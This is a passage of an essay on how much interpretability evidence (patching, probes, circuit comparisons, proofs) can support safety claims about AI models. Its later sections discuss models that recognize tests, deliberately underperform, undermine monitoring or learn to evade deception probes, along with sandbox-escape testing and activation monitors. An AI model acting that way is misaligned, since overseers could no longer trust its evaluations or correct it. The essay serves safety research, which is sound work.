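| Measurement | the value of a quantity | the procedure for measuring it |
| Causal | a relation between cause and effect | the cause, or the background conditions |

The last of these includes invariance, and agreement between methods is closest to the third. If five methods agree that a head copies names in one sentence pattern, the claim becomes more credible for that pattern, but its range of invariance stays the same.

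### What a second method adds

Suppose a claim about a head has a prior probability of 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. A method endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so its endorsement favours the claim four to one and raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. A second method with the same error rates also endorses the claim. The new odds are

(prior odds) × (chance that both endorse a true claim) / (chance that both endorse a false claim)

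If the errors are independent, this is 1/4 × 0.64/0.04, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. If the second method always repeats the first one's answer, it is 1/4 × 0.8/0.2, and the probability stays at 0.5. Most pairs of methods probably fall somewhere in between:

| How often the second method repeats the first | Both endorse a true claim | Both endorse a false claim | Probability of the claim |
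|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% | 4% | 0.80 |
| One time in ten | 65.6% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| Half the time | 72% | 12% | 0.60 |
| Always | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |

Two good methods will often agree because both detect the truth. We call them independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one method's result doesn't help us predict the other's.

A shared flaw also limits how credible agreement can make a claim, however many methods are used. If there is a 5% chance that some flaw makes every method endorse a false claim, starting odds of 1 to 4 can't rise above 1/4 × 1/0.05, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.83.

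Researchers seldom know these percentages, so they need another way to judge whether a method is different enough to be worth adding. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) discusses Jonah Schupbach's proposal that a new method helps if it can distinguish the claim from a rival explanation of the earlier results that nobody has yet ruled out. For example, people could have tested the suspicion about the lenses by pointing Galileo's telescope at a distant building and then visiting it. Harris argues that the proposal has limits when the evidence comes from models. It seems better suited to experiments on a neural network, where researchers can often name the rival explanations and test them.

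### Gradients and patching

Edge attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching, and researchers usually run both methods with the same prompts, corrupted inputs and output measure. If the results agree, researchers can conclude only that the estimate was close.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows why error from attribution patching's linear approximation is still worth ruling out. Suppose the output measure is M(a) = a², where a is a component's activation, and patching changes a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but attribution patching multiplies the slope at a = 1, which is 2, by the change in activation, δ = 2, and estimates only 4. Zhang and Wang add a second-order correction, ½M″(a)δ², which is 4 here and makes the estimate exact. In a real network, the correction leaves some error because the output isn't a quadratic function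 of the activation.

Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranked 7th on the indirect object task when they patched it directly. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, and a correction to the estimate raised it to 12th. A large correction relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be unreliable, and researchers can compute this ratio without patching anything. Zhang and Wang recommend checking components with a ratio above about 0.3, and the ratio for head 4.11 was 1.32.

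Exact patching can't reveal errors that it shares with attribution patching. Joshi and colleagues list assumptions behind patching, including that the output measure reflects the property of interest and that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. Attribution patching relies on the same output measure. If a patch's effect comes partly from a dormant circuit, a better approximation will only reproduce that effect more accurately.

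A probe doesn't have these problems because it reads the network's activations without changing them. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that the network may not use what the probe finds. Patching can test whether it does, so agreement between a probe and patching rules out more possible errors than agreement between patching and its approximation.

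The number of methods that agree is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. *Mechanist* (2026), a library of interpretability methods, sorts 32 methods into eleven families, and methods in the same family are likely to share assumptions.

### Comparing methods on the same model

Mueller and colleagues ran a range of circuit-finding methods on the same models and tasks. They used each method to find circuits of ten sizes and plotted faithfulness against size. A method's distance from the model is the area between this curve and the ideal value of 1, so 0 is the best score. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked each method's edges against it directly. The score for this test is the chance that a method ranks an edge in the known circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

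| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Score on known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

All these results are for the indirect object task. A learned mask is a set of on/off switches for edges, which an optimizer adjusts to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. The information flow routes method compares the vectors that components write and read, without intervening on the model.

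In this table, exact patching is the best method on GPT-2, but on Qwen it does much worse than its approximations, and on the known circuit it does worse than random scores. These results are surprising if exact patching is treated as the truth. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They add that the effect of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, in which case patching could measure each edge exactly and still be a poor way to choose a set of edges.

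Four methods come within 0.03 of a perfect score on GPT-2, but this doesn't show that they found the same circuit, because the score measures only how each circuit behaves. A method's score on real models also doesn't predict how well it finds a known circuit. Information flow routes do about as well as EAP-IG on the known circuit but far worse on the other two models.

Methods can also agree in failing to find something. Mueller and colleagues looked for a "carry the one" variable in models that add two-digit numbers. In Gemma-2 2B, all five of their methods did about as well as chance. The model may have no such variable, or, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, it might represent the variable nonlinearly. All five methods looked for it in the whole activation vector or in particular directions within it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with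 nonlinear components later did substantially better in the benchmark's competition for locating variables. This doesn't prove that Gemma has a carry variable, but it is a reason not to treat the five failures as independent evidence.

In the circuit-finding part of the same competition, combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between methods, but not errors they share.

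The ranking of methods depends on the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC, an older method that tests edges by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output. In the four larger models it studied, ACDC circuits reached 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size reached only 2–15%. The circuits had largely different edges, which the paper takes as further evidence that many structures can serve one function. But at this size, the difference may only show that the EAP-IG circuits were too small to work.

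Conclusions can vary a great deal even within one family of methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) combined published choices of discovery method, ablation, corruption, output measure, circuit size, prompt and seed into 15,840 settings for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used. Two settings chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common described a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

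Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore carry information, though perhaps less than readers of a single circuit would assume. The study covers one task in one small model, and more than half of the surviving circuits used the same output measure. In Woodward's terms, it tests inferential robustness. Agreement across all the settings would have made the analysis more credible, but it would not have ruled out errors common to the whole family.

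### Several explanations that pass the same tests

So far, the worry has been that methods share errors. A different problem is that several incompatible explanations may pass a perfectly reliable test.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched in two ways:

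- **Circuit first:** They ran every subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for every consistent way to label the neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each.
- **Algorithm first:** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

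One neuron can have two labels that both fit every input. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will call it an OR gate, and one who sets the cut-off at 1.5 will call it an AND gate.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Many of the explanations presumably differ only slightly, and XOR has so few inputs that there is little to test them on. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that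 distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

In terms of the earlier calculation, a test that two explanations both pass doesn't change the odds between them. If an explanation and one rival each start with a probability of 0.2, and tests eliminate all the other explanations, each ends up at 0.5.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report something similar in GPT-2. They searched for subgraphs that could do the indirect object task with every other edge set to zero, and penalized the search for reusing edges from earlier solutions. Two of the subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, so their Jaccard index was only 0.041. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Twenty subgraphs found this way had only 11 edges in common.

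Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active together when the model runs normally, but one of their results casts doubt on this. When they deleted only the first subgraph, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second subgraph's edges remained. If the second subgraph were a separate working mechanism, the model should still have been able to do the task, unless the few edges it shared with the first were essential or other parts of the model interfered with it.

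The test is also lenient, because a subgraph passes if it ranks one name above the other by any margin. Chen and colleagues tried another discovery method with two training goals. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when circuits only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The more demanding test therefore allowed less variation between solutions, but still allowed more than one.

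They also found a path of only three edges that gets 86.7% of the sentences right by itself. It runs from the input through the first MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of names it attends to. With only its values connected, the path can't control where the head attends, so the head probably lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. That would be enough to favour "Mary" when "John" occurs twice. If so, the path should not clearly favour either name when both occur twice, and should favour "John" when "Mary" occurs three times. The full model still favours "Mary" in both cases. Prompts like these could distinguish between two explanations that look equally good on the original sentences.

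Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique if it is good enough for prediction or control. Two circuits usually imply different effects of removing some edge, so a researcher can test which is right. They differ in this way from the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions for every experiment and are both used by physicists.

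### Designing a triangulation

Triangulation means testing one claim with several methods whose errors are independent. Take the claim that a certain head copies the right name to the output on two-name prompts. Four kinds of method could each test something it implies:

| Method | Expected result if the claim is true | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | the head's output at the last word predicts the right name | later components may ignore this information |
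| Patching | an activation from a prompt with another name raises that name's score | the combination may never occur naturally, and later components may compensate |
| Weight analysis | the head's weights turn each name's vector into a higher score for that name | the head may attend to something else on real prompts |
| Training intervention | a model retrained without heads that can copy does worse or learns another method | retraining also changes other parts |

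If all four tests gave the expected result, a rival explanation would have to account for four rather different mistakes. By contrast, EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching would all belong in the second row. The training intervention takes the most compute. It is also the least direct test because it produces a different network, so it is better evidence of why such heads develop than of what this one does.

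Even these four methods may share a source of error, such as the researcher's choice of prompts. A well-designed study would therefore include prompts for which the leading rival explanations predict different answers. It would also run the same tests on heads that should fail them, and test the original head on unrelated tasks in case it matters for almost everything.

Researchers could estimate how independent two methods are by testing them on networks with known mechanisms. Suppose each method supports 20 out of 100 false claims. If their errors were independent, both methods would support the same false claim in about 4 cases. If this happens in 12 cases, the second method adds much less evidence, and support from both raises a prior of 0.2 only to about 0.6. These figures apply to the network being studied only if the known networks resemble it, which is difficult to establish.

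The number of methods the researcher tried also matters. Suppose ten independent methods each have a 20% chance of endorsing a false claim. The chance that at least two of them endorse it is 62%, so a paper that reports only two agreeing methods may be supporting a false claim. Choosing the methods in advance and reporting every result would prevent this selective reporting.

### When methods disagree

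In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Jacob Stegenga defines robustness as support for a hypothesis from multiple techniques with independent background assumptions. He thinks philosophers have praised it too readily, because different techniques often disagree. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) quotes him as calling robustness "worse than useless" when techniques disagree, and replies with examples from clinical research.

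Stegenga separates inconsistent evidence, where one result supports a claim and another contradicts it, from incongruent evidence, where the results are hard to compare. A probe with 95% accuracy and a patch that lowers the logit difference by 0.6 are incongruent. Neither number can be converted into the other, so researchers first have to work out what each result implies about the claim. *Evidential Discord in Observational Cosmology* describes a case in between. Astronomers get different values for the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, from approaches with different background assumptions, and changing one of those assumptions might make the values compatible.

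In interpretability, results that appear to disagree may often be compatible. Suppose a probe finds the right name in a head's output, but ablating the head doesn't change the network's answer. The network may not use the information, or later components may be compensating for the ablation (self-repair). Repeating the ablation with later components frozen can distinguish the two. If the answer now changes, the head was contributing to it, and the original results were compatible.

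A negative result is weaker evidence against a mechanism when the method often misses real effects. Suppose that, because of self-repair, ablation detects only 30% of the heads that matter, and that it wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Suppose also that another method, whose errors are independent of ablation's, has already raised the probability that a head matters to 0.5. If ablation then finds no effect, the odds become 0.7/0.95, which lowers the probability only to 0.42. If it finds an effect, the probability rises to 0.86.

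Treating each method's result as a vote would ignore such differences. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, argues against Stegenga that combining evidence is relevantly different from combining voters' preferences. In the case of head 4.11, EAP and another gradient method could outvote exact patching two to one, but both gradient methods would be estimating what patching measures directly. A researcher who wants to know what happens when that head is patched should use the patching result and discard the estimates. Patching the head alone isn't enough to settle whether it belongs in a circuit, which also requires a test that changes several components together.

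## Can interpretability evidence support safety claims about untested situations?

Even if four independent tests agree about an attention head, they support a claim only about the kinds of prompt that researchers tried. Developers who release a model also need to know about untested prompts, because some failures are too rare to show up in testing. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but a service with a million conversations a day will have about ten cases a day. An account of how the model works might help, just as an engineer who knows how a bridge carries weight can draw some conclusions about loads it has never carried.

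### From a mechanism to a safety claim

Suppose researchers find that a model computes a number h, roughly how harmful a request seems, and refuses when h is high. They could then argue as follows:

1. On the test prompts, the model has a mechanism that computes h and refuses when h is high.
2. This mechanism governs whether the model refuses those prompts.
3. It will still govern refusal in deployment.
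4. Therefore the model will refuse harmful requests in deployment.

Patching and similar experiments can support the first two premises. The third is a claim of invariance, because it requires "the model refuses when h is high" to stay true under any changes in deployment. Suppose that in the toy network from earlier, Y is safe up to 20. Tests with the gate at 1 and X no higher than 10 would support the linear rule and never produce an unsafe value, but at X = 12 the network outputs 30.

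The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all three premises are true. If someone writes a harmful request in code and h stays low, the model will comply, even though the mechanism works as described. The argument also needs h to be high for every harmful request, which is another claim of invariance.

Both claims have to hold under at least three kinds of change. The most obvious is new inputs, since users write in more languages, at greater length and about more subjects than any test covers. Much smaller changes, such as replacing names with letters, made a circuit fail.

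Developers also train their models further, which changes the weights. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 stopped being a Name Mover while the model's performance stayed steady. Behavioural tests alone would not have shown that an earlier account of that head was out of date.

The third change is in whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. Let R be 1 when the model recognizes a test and 0 when it doesn't, and suppose it refuses reliably only when R is 1. If R is 1 in every test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem. Researchers could try to write tests that look just like real use. They could also look for the model's internal representation of R and set it to 0 during a test, which requires more than observing behaviour. But if the model still refused, that would be weak evidence that its refusals don't depend on R if it also represented R somewhere else, or if later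 components compensated for the change.

### Why causes should predict better in new conditions

Statisticians worked on a similar problem before interpretability researchers did. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published a method for finding causes called invariant prediction. It relies on the idea that a variable's direct causes predict it in the same way in every environment, while other predictors may work in one environment and fail in the next. For an outcome Y and a set S of possible causes, the method looks for an equation

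Y = β · X_S + noise

with the same coefficients β and the same distribution of noise in every environment. It has three steps:

1. Collect data from several environments, such as different hospitals.
2. For each set of possible causes, test whether one equation fits all the environments, and discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, with Y = 2X + noise of variance 1 and Z = Y + noise of variance 5. X has a variance of 1 in the first environment and 3.5 in the second. The slope for predicting Y from X is 2 in both environments, so X alone passes. The slope for predicting Y from Z is 0.50 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so Z alone fails. The empty set also fails, because Y varies more in the second environment. X and Z together pass, because the best equation for predicting Y from both is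 the same in each environment. The method returns X, the only variable in both passing sets.

If its assumptions hold, the method has a probability chosen by the researcher, such as 95%, of reporting only direct causes, although it may miss some. One assumption is that the environments don't change how Y depends on its causes. New prompts don't change a network's weights, but further training does and can alter that dependence, so the guarantee would not carry over to the retrained model.

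The environments also have to differ in the right ways. If they are identical, every set passes, including the empty one, so the method identifies no causes. That is sensible when the data are uninformative, but interpretability researchers have no comparable safeguard when all their test prompts are alike.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

If causes predict better in new conditions, the internal variables a model uses should predict its behaviour there better than variables that merely correlate with it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether the model's answers were right, first on familiar prompts and then on prompts they had changed in ways that shouldn't matter.

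Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is still using a mechanism they have already identified. For the indirect object task, the key variable is whether the right name comes first or second. They first find the directions in the residual stream that carry this variable, by searching for directions that change the answer as expected when copied from one prompt to another. They then test a new prompt as follows:

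1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the part of the activation that carries the position.
2. Copy it into a run on an old prompt that the model answered correctly, such as one that starts with "Alice and Bob".
3. If the model's answer to the new prompt was the first name, check that the patched run gives "Alice".
4. Repeat with other old prompts and average the results.

A low average suggests that the answer didn't come from the usual mechanism and may be wrong. Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the last token. They scored each by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. In this table, the first figure is for familiar prompts and the second for changed ones:

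| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Indirect object, names in another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

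The probe for the price task was the best of the three on familiar prompts, but it did little better than guessing once the currency changed. On reworded indirect object prompts, which are not in the table, the probe's score fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings.

This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help on unfamiliar inputs. But the method doesn't show in advance that the mechanism will still operate. It checks this separately for each new prompt, which requires running the model on that prompt first and then again for every old prompt used in the comparison. It can also miss cases where the mechanism computes the wrong position and the model answers accordingly. And it still relies on the invariance assumption that the same directions carry the same variable on the new prompts.

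The method's advantage over confidence was largest where researchers understood the mechanism best. The multiple-choice questions cover subjects from law to algebra, so Huang and colleagues could use only a partial account of the mechanism, based on the questions' shared format, and the gain was small. The gain was also only 0.03 on reworded prompts in the instruction-following task. Of the four tasks, this one is closest to what developers want to know about safety.

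Evidence for the second premise may not support the third. Huang and colleagues found that some representations in earlier layers had strong causal effects but poorly predicted whether the model would answer changed prompts correctly. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer will be right. They would therefore prefer the variable that better predicts the model's mistakes when causal effects are equally strong.

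### Does a consistent circuit mean consistent behaviour?

A researcher could ask whether the model uses the same circuit for a whole class of problems, instead of checking prompts individually. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) scores each edge by the average effect of ablating it, as other discovery methods do, but applies no cut-off and calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. To compare two kinds of problem, Sun ranks the edges by score for each and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. A model's circuit stability is the average correlation between kinds of problem.

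Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with one to eight digits in each number, which gave 64 kinds of problem. With a minimum correlation of 0.6, these fell into roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number. A model that used the fact that a + b equals b + a would treat them alike, but swapping the order changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points for some pairs. Accuracy declined smoothly within a group but dropped steeply between some neighbouring kinds of problem in different groups.

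Stability isn't always desirable, as Sun shows with true-or-false expressions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5. Parentheses make no difference in an expression that contains only "not" and one truth value, but the model used a different circuit when they were present, and its performance fell by 40%. Parentheses can matter when an expression also contains "and". For example, "not (True and False)" is true, while "(not True) and False" is false. The model again used different circuits, but its performance was steadier.

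These results suggest that researchers could compare circuits before trusting an account of how a model works. If the circuits for short and long sums differ, an account based on short sums is a poor basis for predictions about long ones. However, Sun compared circuits with accuracy on problems that the models had already tried, so the match is evidence of a correlation but does not show that circuit comparisons can predict accuracy in advance.

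The comparison can also mislead in two ways. Two circuits with different heads may carry out the same algorithm, as in Pythia. Sun counts this as instability, arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex and so likely to generalize less well. A model can also use the same circuit every time and still be consistently wrong or harmful.

Step-by-step reasoning increased both accuracy and circuit stability when Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged statements about sports. But Sun divided these statements at random, and acknowledges that this in effect measures how much the circuit varies between samples. The result therefore shows more about whether the circuit stays the same across samples of the same kind of question than about whether it would stay the same on new kinds.

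### Probes for deception

A probe needs only one run of the model, so it takes much less compute than counterfactual simulation and is easier to use on every conversation. Researchers have trained probes to detect deception, often with excellent results on data similar to the training set.

*Rift* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that was trained on honest and false answers about 12 facts in one domain (geography, science or history) and tested on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 in every case, but the lies in all three domains shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the template instead of deception. In terms of invariant prediction, the environments differed in topic but not in the template, which is the cue a bad probe would use. A stricter test would train the probe on one form of deception and test it on another.

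Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes with AUROC scores above 0.96 on clean benchmarks were fragile when the test data differed from the training data. After Kumar added text in a variety of styles to the training data, the new probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The narrowness of the original training data also explained why probes had seemed to work less well in larger models.

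Kumar's result is encouraging because it means the fragility came from the training data, not from a basic limit on linear probes. It also fits the logic of invariant prediction, since a probe can't rely on one style if the training data includes many. But a new style is only one kind of change, and success on new styles does not show that the probe would detect a new form of deception or a model that had recognized that it was being tested.

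*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes also perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. The paper notes that language models themselves have trouble with both, so this is not very surprising. It is still a serious limitation for a monitor, because long conversations give a model or a malicious user more opportunities to cause harm.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) treats probe generalization as a problem of choosing the right activation directions for the probe to read.

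A probe may also have to keep working after further training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that it can do so after distillation (training one model to imitate another). That is evidence about one form of training, so a developer who trained a model to be less deceptive would still need to retest the old probe.

### Proofs that cover every input

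A proof can cover every input, including those that were never tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) derives such proofs for small transformers that output the largest of K input numbers. These models have one layer of attention and no MLPs.

If there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4, someone could prove the model's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. An account of the mechanism allows a shorter proof. Suppose the account is that an attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. In a simplified version, the researcher checks two facts in the weights:

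- The head always gives the largest number at least 90% of its attention.
- Full attention to a number adds 10 to that number's score and between −3 and 2 to every other score.

The right answer then scores at least 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−3), or 8.7. A wrong answer scores at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8. The model is therefore right on every input. To show this, the researcher only had to check a few thousand values describing how pairs of numbers interact, instead of running the model 17 million times.

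Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a verifier that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Because the verifier must use the actual weights, a mistaken explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof, not a false guarantee. This is an important advantage over the other kinds of evidence, where a mistaken explanation can produce a confident but wrong prediction.

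Proofs become difficult when the weights don't match the account exactly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* calls these mismatches structureless errors and identifies the way they compound as a key obstacle. Suppose the right answer leads a wrong one by 5.9, and 100 small deviations can each move that gap by 0.1 in either direction. If their directions are unrelated, together they typically move the gap by about 1, so the model would almost never make a mistake. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the same way and reduce the gap by 10, so it would fail.

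Larger models have more components and more layers in which errors can build up. They also have MLPs and LayerNorm, which the models in that paper lacked. One remedy the paper suggests is to replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior. This would make the method easier to scale but weaken its protection against rare inputs and against people who search for them.

Extending proofs to safety raises a further problem because "a safe answer" has no formal definition, unlike "the largest number". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are also about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, so a proof about all of them would have to rely almost entirely on the model's structure.

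If such a proof were possible, it would also solve the problem of models recognizing tests. A model with fixed weights can recognize a test only from its input, and the proof would cover both inputs that look like tests and inputs that don't. It would not cover further training, but a developer could rerun the verifier on the new weights with the old explanation. A much weaker bound would suggest that the explanation no longer fits.

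### Safety cases and monitoring

In the meantime, developers have to decide without proofs whether to train and release models. A safety case is a document that sets out the argument for such a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar definition that also covers training. Both definitions mention a particular context, so a safety case needs a stated domain of validity for the same reason that a circuit claim does.

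For some models, behavioural tests would not be enough to support a safety claim. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities and undermine monitoring. A low score from such a model could mean that it lacked the capability or that it was hiding it. Interpretability evidence could help distinguish these cases, provided that the model's concealment didn't also distort that evidence.

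OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its actions.) It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Evidence from a less capable model may not apply to the next one, which is a worry about invariance.

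OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that developers should track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds that would block further progress. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes some of the procedures for challenging a safety case. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new finding could invalidate the case, OpenAI would follow a plan to immediately pause all affected runs. These procedures don't establish the third premise, but they give people a chance to act when it turns out to be false.

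OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The evaluations tested behaviour rather than mechanisms, but a safety argument based on mechanisms also has to show that what was found in testing holds in use.

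Developers already use internal evidence to monitor models as they run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

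Using a classifier to monitor a model's activations requires less invariance than inferring safe behaviour from a mechanism. The classifier can be useful even if the model behaves differently in deployment, as long as the activations that indicate trouble stay recognizable. Counterfactual simulation has the same advantage. But the classifier may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs that make the model fail.

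OpenAI doesn't rely on the classifiers alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can access. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. If developers can be confident that these restrictions will hold, they don't need to know what the model will do in every situation. However, they are still assuming that the restrictions will hold in untested situations. OpenAI tests this assumption by having its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

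### When weaker evidence helps and when it misleads

Internal evidence can reveal a danger without being invariant. If researchers find that a model conceals its capabilities in one test, and show by intervention which mechanism causes it, the developer has a reason to delay release whether or not the mechanism operates elsewhere. A claim that the model never conceals anything would need evidence covering all the relevant conditions. An experiment that would be strong evidence of danger if it found a problem can therefore be only weak evidence of safety if it finds nothing.

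An imperfect monitor can also reduce harm. Suppose a model would cause 100 harmful incidents a month without a monitor, and tests suggest that the monitor stops 80% of them. If it stops only 50% in deployment, there will be 50 incidents instead of the expected 20. But if the developer relies on the test result to give four times as many people access, expecting 80 incidents, there will be 200, twice as many as with no monitor and the original number of users. The evidence is equally good in both cases, but relying on it leads to harm in the second because the developer expanded access on the assumption that the monitor would still stop 80% of incidents.

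False alarms are another limitation. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive conversations but also flags 1% of honest ones, a million conversations will produce 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The probe could still help choose which conversations to examine more closely, as OpenAI's classifiers do, but an alert alone would be weak evidence that the model had lied.

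Using a measurement can also change what it means, which was Lucas's objection to basing policy on the Phillips curve. If developers rewarded a model for low scores on a deception probe, the model might become more honest, or it might learn to deceive in a way that the probe doesn't detect. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines state that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring of it. Developers have the same reason to leave a probe out of the training reward if they want it to stay informative. Even this may not be enough if they keep retraining the model until the probe finds nothing, because that process also favours models that the probe fails to catch.
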